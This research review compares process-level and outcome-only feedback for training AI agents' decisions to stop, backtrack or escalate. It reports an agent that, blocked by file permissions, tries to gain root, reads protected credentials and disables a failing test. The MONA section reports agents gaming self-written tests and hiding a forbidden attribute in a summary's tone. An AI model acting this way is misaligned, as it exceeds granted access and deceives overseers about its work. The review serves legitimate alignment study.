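# Process-level feedback on when AI agents stop, backtrack or escalate, compared with outcome-only feedback

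## Control decisions, and the two kinds of feedback an agent can learn from

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a shell command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next action. It also makes control decisions, which are choices about how to proceed: whether to continue, check something, backtrack (abandon a line of work and return to an earlier point), stop and answer, abstain, or escalate (hand the task to a human or a stronger model). Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which can use two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback depends only on the final result of an attempt, while process feedback scores intermediate steps, stated beliefs or control decisions. Researchers disagree about whether agents need process feedback to learn good control decisions or can learn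 them well enough from outcome feedback alone.

### A repair that could not succeed

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash that had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library. The researchers had set up the environment so that root, the administrator account, owned the source folder and no one else could write to it. When its first edit failed, the agent rightly investigated, checking who owned the file and trying to change the permissions, which the system refused at step 5. The agent now had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could help, so it should have asked a person. Instead it retried the write, tried to gain root access and read protected credentials, edited a throwaway copy, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget of 80 steps ran out.

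An ordinary repair has other decision points. If the edit goes through and a second test breaks, the agent can fix the edit or undo it. Later it has to decide when to declare the job done, and whether to rerun the tests first. These choices can make successful runs very different. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both fixed the same issue in the testing tool pytest. A pass/fail score rates them as equal, although one took 10 steps with no failed actions and the other took 49, with repeated failures and recoveries.

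Escalating at the first sign of trouble would also be a mistake. Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes temporary faults that clear on a retry, and an agent that hands off immediately fails those cases. The larger problem in their data, though, is agents persisting too long. On tasks that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence of that need, but 33.5% exhausted their budget anyway.

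Agents in everyday use do stop to ask. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to request missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is mildly encouraging, but as Anthropic points out, we can't tell from these counts whether the questions came at the right moments.

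### Monitoring and control

The sqlparse agent had the evidence but did not act on it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) provides psychological terms for describing this. It splits cognition into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates the model. In control, information flows the other way, and the meta level starts, continues or ends an action. The paper compares monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells you nothing about the other end of the line, so control needs monitoring to supply its information.

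The loop also goes wrong in people. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they then recalled only 49%. They may have felt sure and been mistaken, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have quit before they felt sure, which would be a failure of control. We can't tell which from the recall score alone, and the same ambiguity comes up whenever an agent answers too early.

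Several works from 2026 apply this scheme to language models. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) counts judgments of uncertainty, performance or progress as monitoring, and planning, choice of strategy and reallocation of effort as control. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) treats attempts to solve a problem as the object level, and the model's self-assessments plus a learned rule that acts on them as the meta level. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) stresses that monitoring and control can be disconnected in either direction: a system can have accurate information about its errors and never adjust, or it can apply a blanket policy, such as double-checking everything, that ignores which answers are doubtful.

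Language models' main problem seems to be failing to act on their own confidence estimates. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier studies, in which models' reported confidence correlated with correctness but often failed to guide their actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also describes the evidence for control as thinner than the evidence for monitoring.

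*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how often models answer a question they have just described as open. Before each action, models that read both images and text wrote down which answers they still considered possible. Before any extra training, the models committed to a single answer on 3 to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several answers, depending on the setting.

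### What a reward on the result teaches

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program scores the result, for instance 1 if the repaired code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of high-scoring rollouts more likely and the text of low-scoring ones less likely.

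The algorithm that matters most here is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model alongside the first to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops that model and compares rollouts of the same task with one another. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

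$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in that rollout (every word or piece of a word that the model wrote) gets this same number.

Suppose four rollouts attempt one repair:

- one finds the bug, fixes it and runs the tests;
- one guesses at a fix, submits it untested, and happens to be right;
- one tracks the bug to the correct function and undoes a bad edit, but its final patch fails;
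- one flails throughout and fails.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the untested submission as much as the tested one, and discourages the well-judged undo as much as the flailing. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general result as a theorem: when only the output is rewarded and there is no discounting over time, GRPO ranks rollouts against each other but gives no information about which parts of a rollout earned the score.

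Outcome feedback can still teach control decisions. If rollouts that run the tests pass more often than rollouts that don't, training will favor testing over thousands of comparisons, as the lucky guesses average out. But this signal is noisy, and the noise gets worse as rollouts get longer and each decision accounts for less of the result.

The sqlparse task shows a different limit. Every honest rollout scores 0, including one that stops at step 5 and files a clear request for help. When all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, all the advantages are zero, and *ProCAP* (2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the outcome. If the scoring program overlooked a disabled test, the rollout that disabled it would score higher than the honest ones, and training would favor it. A designer can avoid the all-zero group by counting a justified handoff as a success, which is still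 outcome feedback but with a better definition of the outcome.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of coding agents by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of passing runs had deficient processes, such as blind retries or missing verification. But it is easy to misjudge which processes are deficient. Shu and colleagues searched 2,500 runs for those that ended without a recognised test command among the last few actions after the final edit. This apparent carelessness occurred in 63.2% of successful runs and 58.2% of failed ones, so penalising it in training would have affected a larger share of the successful runs.

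### Three things that process feedback can score

Process feedback lets credit vary between the steps of a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that uses a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. This version scores each step of each rollout, normalises the scores across the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. A bad early step therefore no longer lowers the credit for good steps after it. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats process reward models as a form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an attempt contributed to its success or failure.

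"Scoring a step" can mean three different things. Suppose an agent patches a function, writes that it is 90% sure of the fix, and submits without running the tests. A trainer could score the correctness of the step, which is whether the patch fixes the bug. The trainer could also score the expressed confidence by checking whether fixes the agent calls 90% sure work nine times out of ten. Or the trainer could score the control decision, which is whether the agent should have submitted given what it had seen. Submitting without running the tests may be reckless even if the patch is correct.

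Sin and colleagues used a puzzle to separate confidence from control. An object sits under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and not found it, so cups 2 and 4 each have probability one half. That distribution is the posterior, which is the probability of each possible answer given the evidence so far. The simulator can compute it exactly, and the researchers used it to score the agent's stated belief and its action separately.

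| Stated belief | Action | Posterior score for belief | Posterior score for action | Judge who sees the answer | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 possible | Lift cup 2 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 1/2 | comes later |
| All cups possible | Lift cup 2 | −2.64 | 0.00 | 1/4 | comes later |
| Cups 2 and 4 possible | Answer "cup 4" | −0.07 | −7.42 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Only cup 4 possible | Answer "cup 4" | −9.92 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

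In the third row, the agent has the right belief but makes the wrong decision, a single-turn example of monitoring without control. Feedback on beliefs alone would correct almost nothing there. The penalty of −7.42 for answering is the same whether or not the object is under cup 4, whereas the outcome reward gives full credit for a lucky guess. The main version of Sin and colleagues' method uses only the action score, not the belief.

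These scores can come from people marking steps by hand or from sampled continuations, which involve restarting the agent from a given point, letting it run to the end several times, and counting the successes. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this at the start and end of a segment of a run and credits the segment with the difference in success rate. This is arguably a finer-grained form of outcome feedback, since the label is based only on final results.

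A language model can also act as judge, but this requires a model call at every step. The judge column in the table shows that a judge that knows where the object is gives full marks to "only cup 4" when that happens to be true, and half marks to the belief that the evidence supports. A simulator that computes the posterior avoids this problem, but it must be able to list every possible hidden answer, which is easy with four cups and much harder with a bug in a real code base.

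Some schemes combine feedback from more than one source. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) introduces gaps and contradictions into coding tasks, has people validate them, and rewards the agent for how well it asks for help. Researchers disagree about how far to trust step labels of any kind.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measures of whether process feedback improves monitoring capture different things. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures it by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher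 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

Imagine three agents that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| How the agent states confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
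|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 95% on all its right answers, 85% on all its wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The agent that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the right ones. That makes its confidence useless for control decisions, because any rule of the form "check the answer if confidence is below some threshold" would check every answer or none. The agent in the last row is badly overconfident about its errors, yet the rule "check anything below 90%" would catch all of them. The two agents have nearly the same Brier score because that score combines calibration with discrimination.

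The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which matters for training because an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Liu and colleagues warn that AUROC mixes the quality of self-assessment with skill at the task. A gain on any one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that an agent will make better decisions about when to check, stop or ask.

### Three positions

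Sin and colleagues hold that training should supervise control directly: if an agent's beliefs are adequate but its decisions ignore them, the reward should score those decisions. Others prefer to rely on outcomes. They argue that a well-designed reward on the final result, one that also counts a justified handoff or an honest probability, already favours good control, and that step scores add work for little gain. Sceptics are wary of any step-level feedback, because step labels can be wrong and an agent can learn to satisfy the scorer without doing the task any better.

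## The case for supervising control decisions directly

Most arguments for scoring control decisions directly start from the problem that outcome rewards credit lucky guesses. The others concern tasks where the result arrives too late to train on, or never arrives.

### Right answers for bad reasons

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a leading cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Two sensible rules, trusting your own judgment and trusting people who know more, conflicted, and her skill lay in choosing between them. The paper calls such rules object-level strategies and treats the choice between them as metacognition. It argues that AI systems struggle particularly with this choice.

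In their view, part of the problem is that ordinary training minimises a loss computed on a model's outputs. This may favour good ways of choosing a strategy, but only indirectly. It is hard to tell which strategies the model has learned, so a human judge may approve an output that the model produced for the wrong reasons.

They propose two remedies. In the first, the model learns to select the right strategy, for instance to recognise when a case calls for intellectual humility, and then learns to carry that strategy out. The second starts by testing whether the model can plausibly explain its strategies on benchmark cases, then trains strategy and output together, so that the model has to both recognise that a case calls for humility and reason accordingly. Both could judge the model against what a wise person would do, or by how acceptable its explanation is.

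Neither proposal comes with an experiment. The second also relies on explanations, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge AI systems can confabulate. The two-stage version is closer to scoring control decisions, but it requires someone to know the right choice in every training case. That is easy in the cardiologist example but much harder for a half-finished software repair.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer, then repeated the cycle. In the simplest process-based version, the model learned to imitate solutions written by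 people. Some versions also used a reward model. The outcome reward model learned from final-answer labels to predict whether an attempt would succeed, while the process reward model learned from human judgments of each step.

| Training | Reward model used to pick the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | none (majority vote) | 23.5% | 19.8% |
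| On human-written solutions | none (majority vote) | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers | outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Against an outcome reward model | outcome | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| On human-written solutions, then against a process reward model | process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two approaches have similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, but differ more in how often correct answers contain reasoning errors. Training on final answers, without starting from human-written solutions, reduced that rate to 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These reasoning-error rates are rough because human raters checked only 200 correct answers per model and did not always agree. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters must identify an error, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough. Some of the errors may also be harmless. In one example, which the researchers chose because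 it was bad, the arithmetic is correct but a sentence has a man going out "6 face masks every day".

The 5.5% result weakens the case for having people label steps. That model had five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise learned only from final-answer labels, yet it closed four fifths of the gap between 12.4% and 3.8%. The reason seems to be that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. So in this setting, feedback on the steps mattered, but it did not have to come from human step labels.

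The researchers warn against assuming that this result carries over to other domains. In mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so the final answer is a good proxy for the steps. The outcome is a weaker proxy for control decisions, because a coding agent that submits without testing may well be right. The study also scored only whether steps were correct. The closest it came to testing a control decision was letting the system abstain on the 30% of questions where its reward model was least confident. This cut final-answer errors about fivefold for models trained on human-written solutions and threefold for the model trained on final answers. But abstention was determined by a threshold on the reward model's score, with no input from the model that wrote the solutions.

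A later comparison on harder problems was more favorable to step labels. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, reward models trained on individual steps beat those trained on results by a significant margin, even when only final answers counted.

The more recent evidence is mixed. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) had people check the reasoning of outcome-trained models on 146 olympiad-type problems, and only 49.6% of the 117 correct answers had sound reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the language model Claude judged 26.28% of another mathematics model's correct answers to be flawed. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a success only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and found that outcome training still improved the success rate, whether the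 model had one attempt or 1,024.

These findings are compatible because outcome training can increase sound reasoning and still leave plenty of unsound reasoning in place. *FAPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which right answers with flawed reasoning persisted throughout training. These answers sped up learning early on, when the model couldn't yet produce a fully correct solution, but may have held it back later.

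In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, forced the model to answer, and measured how much the probability of its eventual answer still had to change. Outcome training of a small model on 40 puzzle tasks raised accuracy, but on 19 of the tasks the reasoning came to matter less. On 18 it ended up with almost no effect, so the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. This is a concern for anyone who infers control decisions from a transcript, because a line such as "let me double-check this" may have no effect on the answer.

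The remedy tested in the same study is some of the better evidence for direct supervision. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for using the reasoning, the models began to use it again and accuracy held up. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before the reinforcement learning also worked. However, the models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the added reward scored whether they used their reasoning rather than whether they stopped or checked at the right time.

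### Two causes and one more test

A numerical example illustrates the argument about luck. An agent has traced a bug to two possible causes, a stale cache or a wrong time zone, each with probability one half. One more test would identify the cause. The agent can submit only one patch, and it scores 1 if the patch fixes the bug and 0 otherwise. A patch aimed at the true cause always works.

Guessing has an expected reward of 1/2. Testing first has an expected reward of $1 - c$, where $c$ is the reward deducted for the extra step. If $c$ is 0.05, the expected reward is 0.95 for testing and 0.50 for guessing. More generally, if the cause the agent considers most likely has probability $p$, submitting it at once earns $p$ on average, and testing is better as long as $p < 1 - c$. When $c$ is 0.05, the agent should test unless it is already 95% sure.

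Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts from this point, two that guess and two that test, and for now testing carries no penalty. The credit each rollout gets then depends on how many of the guesses are right.

| Guesses that happen to be right | Chance | Credit for the two guesses | Credit for the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One | 1/2 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.58 and +0.58 |
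| Neither | 1/4 | −1 and −1 | +1 and +1 |

In the top row, guessing and testing get the same credit, and in the middle row, the lucky guess gets as much credit as either test.

Averaged over the three rows, the outcome reward still favors testing, giving a guess −0.54 and a test +0.54, so with enough groups the agent will learn to test. The objection to outcome rewards is about noise and sample size, though people sometimes overstate it as a claim that these rewards don't distinguish guessing from testing.

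However, the noise can be bad. Restoring the 0.05 penalty for testing changes the top row's rewards to 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference, so the lucky guesses get +1 and the tests get −1. The average still favours testing, but by 0.27 instead of 0.54.

Outcome-only feedback is a less reliable guide to when to test on longer tasks. Suppose the bug is one obstacle among many, and an agent that finds the right cause completes the whole task only one time in ten, while one that guesses completes it one time in twenty. With two guesses and two tests per group and no penalty for testing, 75% of groups give the two choices the same total credit, nearly always because all four rollouts fail. About 17% favour testing, the better choice, and 8% favour guessing. *InT* (2026) argues more generally that when attempts run to hundreds of steps, noise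 can overwhelm the learning signal. Answers then tend to become too long or break off too early, according to the paper, which looks much like a failure to learn when to stop.

All of this also assumes that the agent tests in half of its rollouts. If it tests in only 5% of them, 81% of groups of four contain no test, so GRPO cannot compare guessing with testing in those groups. Each lucky guess also makes guessing more common. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes an idealised model of this problem, in which training on finite samples can settle on the wrong way of solving a problem before any of the rare correct attempts are sampled. More samples after that may not help much.

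A reward on the decision itself would remove the effect of luck. It would score the guess at 0.50 and the test at 0.95 in every rollout, whichever cause turned out to be real. The action score that Sin and colleagues used for the cups puzzle works the same way. In their example of the problem this avoids, two rollouts lift the same cups and then guess differently, and GRPO gives the identical lifts opposite credit.

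However, sampled continuations can also average over luck, without anyone judging the decision. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models on them. In its better variant, the model picks out the step where a failed attempt went wrong. This variant consistently beat standard GRPO on reasoning benchmarks with no outside supervision. In the debugging example, a developer could restart the agent at the fork, try each choice twenty times and see that guessing works about half the time. This requires a lot of extra computation and an environment that can return to an earlier state.

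An outcome reward model like the one in the word-problem study could also do some of this smoothing. If it has trained on many attempts that ended in a guess between two causes, it should predict about a 50% chance of success for such a guess, and so give it about half marks. This works only while the reward model can't identify the true cause any better than the agent can. If it can, it will give a lucky guess full marks, as a judge with the answer key would.

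The argument does not depend on noise when guessing carries no penalty. Suppose the agent may submit as many patches as it likes and only the last one counts. It can try the cache fix and then the time-zone fix, and always get a reward of 1 without running the test. Or suppose no available test can tell the two causes apart. A guess then earns 1/2 on average, while an honest report that two causes remain earns 0. Especially in the second case, the outcome reward ranks the worse decision higher, and more rollouts only make the agent learn it faster. Defenders of outcome feedback can fairly reply that the scoring is wrong and should change, but someone then has to decide how much reward an honest report should get.

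### Results that come late, or that an agent can fake

For some tasks, collecting outcomes to train on is somewhere between expensive and impossible. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that built an AI research assistant, made this case in a 2022 post called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Their examples include government policy, AI safety research and forecasts over several decades, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines. For these tasks, we can instead check whether the work follows a sound method. The post points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no record of earlier launches to learn from.

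The post proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that people understand, and supervising each of those. Its worked example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, finds candidate studies and discards those that fail a list of quality checks. If any remain, the reviewer writes a summary; if none do, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again. The last two instructions are control decisions, one about stopping and one about backtracking, and a supervisor can judge both without learning whether the supplements work.

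Ought also worries about gaming. Any measure of results is a proxy, and a capable enough system will find ways to make results look good without improving them. A business adviser trained on returns learns to do whatever raises the reported returns, which could include tampering with the accounts. Tampering gains it nothing if it is instead trained on whether its decisions look sound to a well-equipped supervisor before the results are in.

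In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with an agent that partly controlled its own evaluation. The agent wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote the code. A language model scored each test case on whether it was valid and correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests and poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests.

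The agent gamed the evaluation even though its test-writing step had its own score. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the reward for later code back to the earlier choice of tests, so the agent is rewarded for writing easy tests. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead trains each step only on its own score, using an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be in place of later rewards. Trained this way on the same scores, the agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

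This is decent but limited evidence for the gaming argument. The episodes had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. It can reduce performance, because an agent trained this way won't discover good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems.

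Another of their results matters for how developers make step labels. In a loan task, the agent had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on it. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result to score the rewrite. This brought back the gaming. The agent hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy picked it up. Step labels from sampled continuations work in much the same way, so they may reduce the effect of luck but keep any flaws in the outcome measure.

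Ought favours process-based systems but concedes that training end to end could almost always do better on any one metric, and that end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in vision and language processing. One comment on its post expresses doubt that anyone running a process-based system would keep it that way, given the pressure to optimise for results. Another raises the objection that nobody has worked out the right processes for the models to follow. Vendrov, also commenting, questions whether process-based systems are easier to make safe as they grow. He thinks that knowing what outcome a system had been optimised for, and in what environment, would let him predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He would consider using scarce human supervision to specify the outcome better.

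Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, wrote the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). He mainly criticizes Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, in which an overseer audits proposed actions before the AI carries them out, but one of his objections also applies to Ought's proposal. He argues that each step the overseer reads is itself the output of a process that nobody can see into, so calling the approach process-based is "almost a shell game".

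He also has an objection that applies directly to control decisions. An AI that is designing a laser sensor says it is unsure about the safety rules and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, and training rewards the AI for proposals that look good to the overseer. It will therefore learn to propose checks that look useful to the overseer, which may not be the ones that would resolve its own confusion. I find no equally direct reply in Ought's post.

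A simulator like the one in the cups puzzle avoids the problem because its action score doesn't depend on what the agent claims not to know, but the overseer of a real engineering project seldom has such a simulator.

### What a handover is worth

When an agent escalates a task, the outcome no longer shows whether it would have succeeded alone. Suppose an agent hands over a repair that it had a 60% chance of finishing, and a colleague spends half an hour fixing the bug. The log records the fix and the time spent, but nobody can tell from this case whether the handover was a good decision.

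*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) discusses a related difficulty, the selective labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. For example, a shop that blocks a purchase as fraudulent doesn't find out whether it was. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which the true answer becomes available only after a human review, so the system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over.

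During training, a developer can often find out what would have happened if an agent had carried on instead of handing over. If the environment allows it, the developer can run two copies of the agent from the same point, one that hands over and one that continues, and compare the results. This takes extra computation. The argument from unseen results is therefore much stronger for agents that learn from real use than for agents in a sandbox.

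Running both copies still doesn't say what the colleague's half hour was worth. Research on learning to defer, which trains a system either to make a prediction or to pass the case to an expert, puts this into an explicit cost. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), a general form of the cost of deferring is

$$c = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the expert is wrong}] + \beta,$$

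where $\alpha$ sets how much the expert's mistakes count and $\beta$ is a fixed charge for asking. The designer chooses both numbers, and with them how unsure the system must be before it asks. If asking is free and the expert is always right, the system should never answer anything itself. If asking costs as much as a mistake, it should never ask. A fixed charge is also a simplification, because, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* notes, the real cost depends on how busy the experts are.

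A developer can assign a value to handovers in the final reward, with 1 for a completed repair, 0.6 for a handover and 0 for a failure. This is still outcome feedback, so the need to value handovers doesn't by itself show that anyone must score the decision to escalate. But a flat 0.6 rewards an agent that hands over at the first error message, without reading it, as much as one that has worked out exactly which permission it lacks. To reward them differently, the scorer has to look at what each agent had found out by the time it stopped.

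## The case that outcome feedback is enough

Defenders of outcome feedback can answer many of these objections without scoring individual steps. Enough data can average out the effects of luck, a better reward can depend on honesty as well as success, and some of the problems may come from the training algorithm rather than the feedback.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

The most general argument comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025), which proves that learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from process labels by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

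The learner works from a fixed set of $n$ attempts, each $H$ steps long, recorded from an older policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means the agent itself. Process labels give the reward for each step, while outcome labels give only the total reward for the attempt. In both cases, the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

The method turns totals back into step rewards. It takes a set of candidate reward functions, picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, and uses it to fill in the missing labels. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then run on the completed data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's predicted total is at most a constant times

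$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate functions, one of which must be the true one.

The data-coverage assumption is that $C$ is not too large, where $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action and how often the old policy did. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the state is just the step number, and the old policy chose by coin flip at each step. A new policy that always takes the first option has $C = 2$. The same ratio for whole attempts would be $2^{20}$, or about a million, because the old policy had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing that exact sequence.

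It isn't obvious that the smaller number should be enough, because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel out. The rewards might be 0.5 too high at step 3 and 0.5 too low at step 7, and the totals would still match. The prediction would then be badly wrong for a new policy that behaves the same at step 3 but differently at step 7.

The proof rules this out using the Markov property, the assumption that the future depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. If the old policy often reached a state by many routes, errors before that state can't systematically cancel errors after it, because what happens next doesn't depend on the route. If the earlier errors varied a lot between routes, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. So at well-visited states, the error so far must be nearly the same on every route, and so must the error still to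 come. The new policy may reach states where this fails, but at most $C$ times as often as the old policy, which rarely reached them.

This guarantee suits a maze better than a language model. If the state is the whole text so far, two attempts that differ by one early word never share a state again. Covering states and actions then means covering whole attempts, and the coverage ratio can grow exponentially, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when discussing a related training method. For the guarantee to be useful for a coding agent, someone would have to show that a coarser description, such as the current files and test results, determines what happens next. That seems doubtful for an agent that rereads its own transcript before every action.

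The theorem's step rewards also simply add up to the total, so the theorem doesn't cover labels that contain information the total lacks, such as a penalty for answering on insufficient evidence.

### Building a process reward out of outcomes

Jia and colleagues also show how to construct a valid process reward from the advantage function when the learner can run the agent onward from any point. An action's advantage is the expected result of taking that action and then following a reference policy, minus the expected result of following that policy from the same state. GRPO makes a crude estimate of the advantage for a whole rollout.

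The reference policy doesn't have to be good. On average, the advantages along a new policy's path add up to the new policy's expected result minus the reference policy's. The reference policy's expected result is fixed, so the policy with the highest average total advantage also does best on the task.

Suppose the reference policy always patches the symptom of a bug, which works 60% of the time. If it instead wrote a test that reproduces the bug, it would always fail, because it never reads the test's output. An agent that wrote the test and read the output would always succeed.

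| Route | Actual success rate | Sum of the reference policy's chances of success | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom, then submit | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Reproduce the bug, then read the output | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4 |

The better route has the higher total advantage, 0.4, which is exactly its improvement over the reference policy. Rewarding each step with the chance of success after it, a common practice, gives the worse route the higher total. Jia and colleagues prove that this mistake can produce a policy that scores at least 1/3 of a point below the best one on a scale from 0 to 1.

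Like other labels from sampled continuations, these rewards cost many extra runs and inherit any flaws in the outcome measure.

### What a polynomial factor costs

A polynomial factor can still be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, with fixed data, the number of attempts needed to learn from total rewards alone grows as $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3$. In the worst case, a 100-step task could therefore need on the order of 100 times as many attempts. The hard case in the proof is a chain of two-way choices with nothing to explore, so the extra attempts are needed entirely because $H$ rewards are compressed into one number.

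*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a milder estimate for a different problem, training a model to verify chains of reasoning. Under its assumptions, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 6.7 for 20-step chains and 21.7 for 100-step chains. On mathematics problems, the measured factor was 4.8, compared with a predicted 6.7.

Ren and Xie derive $H^4$ by assuming that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, but a coding task usually just passes or fails. They prove that if an attempt at an $H$-step task passes only when every step is right, a learner with fixed data may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts. For 20 steps, their bound implies more than 260,000 attempts to get within 1/8 of the best policy's success rate. So many are needed because random attempts almost never succeed and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong.

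This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem. A pass/fail outcome can be written as a sum of step rewards by giving all the reward to the last step, but the state then has to record whether every earlier step was right. Random attempts almost never reach the state in which every earlier step was right, so $C$ becomes enormous.

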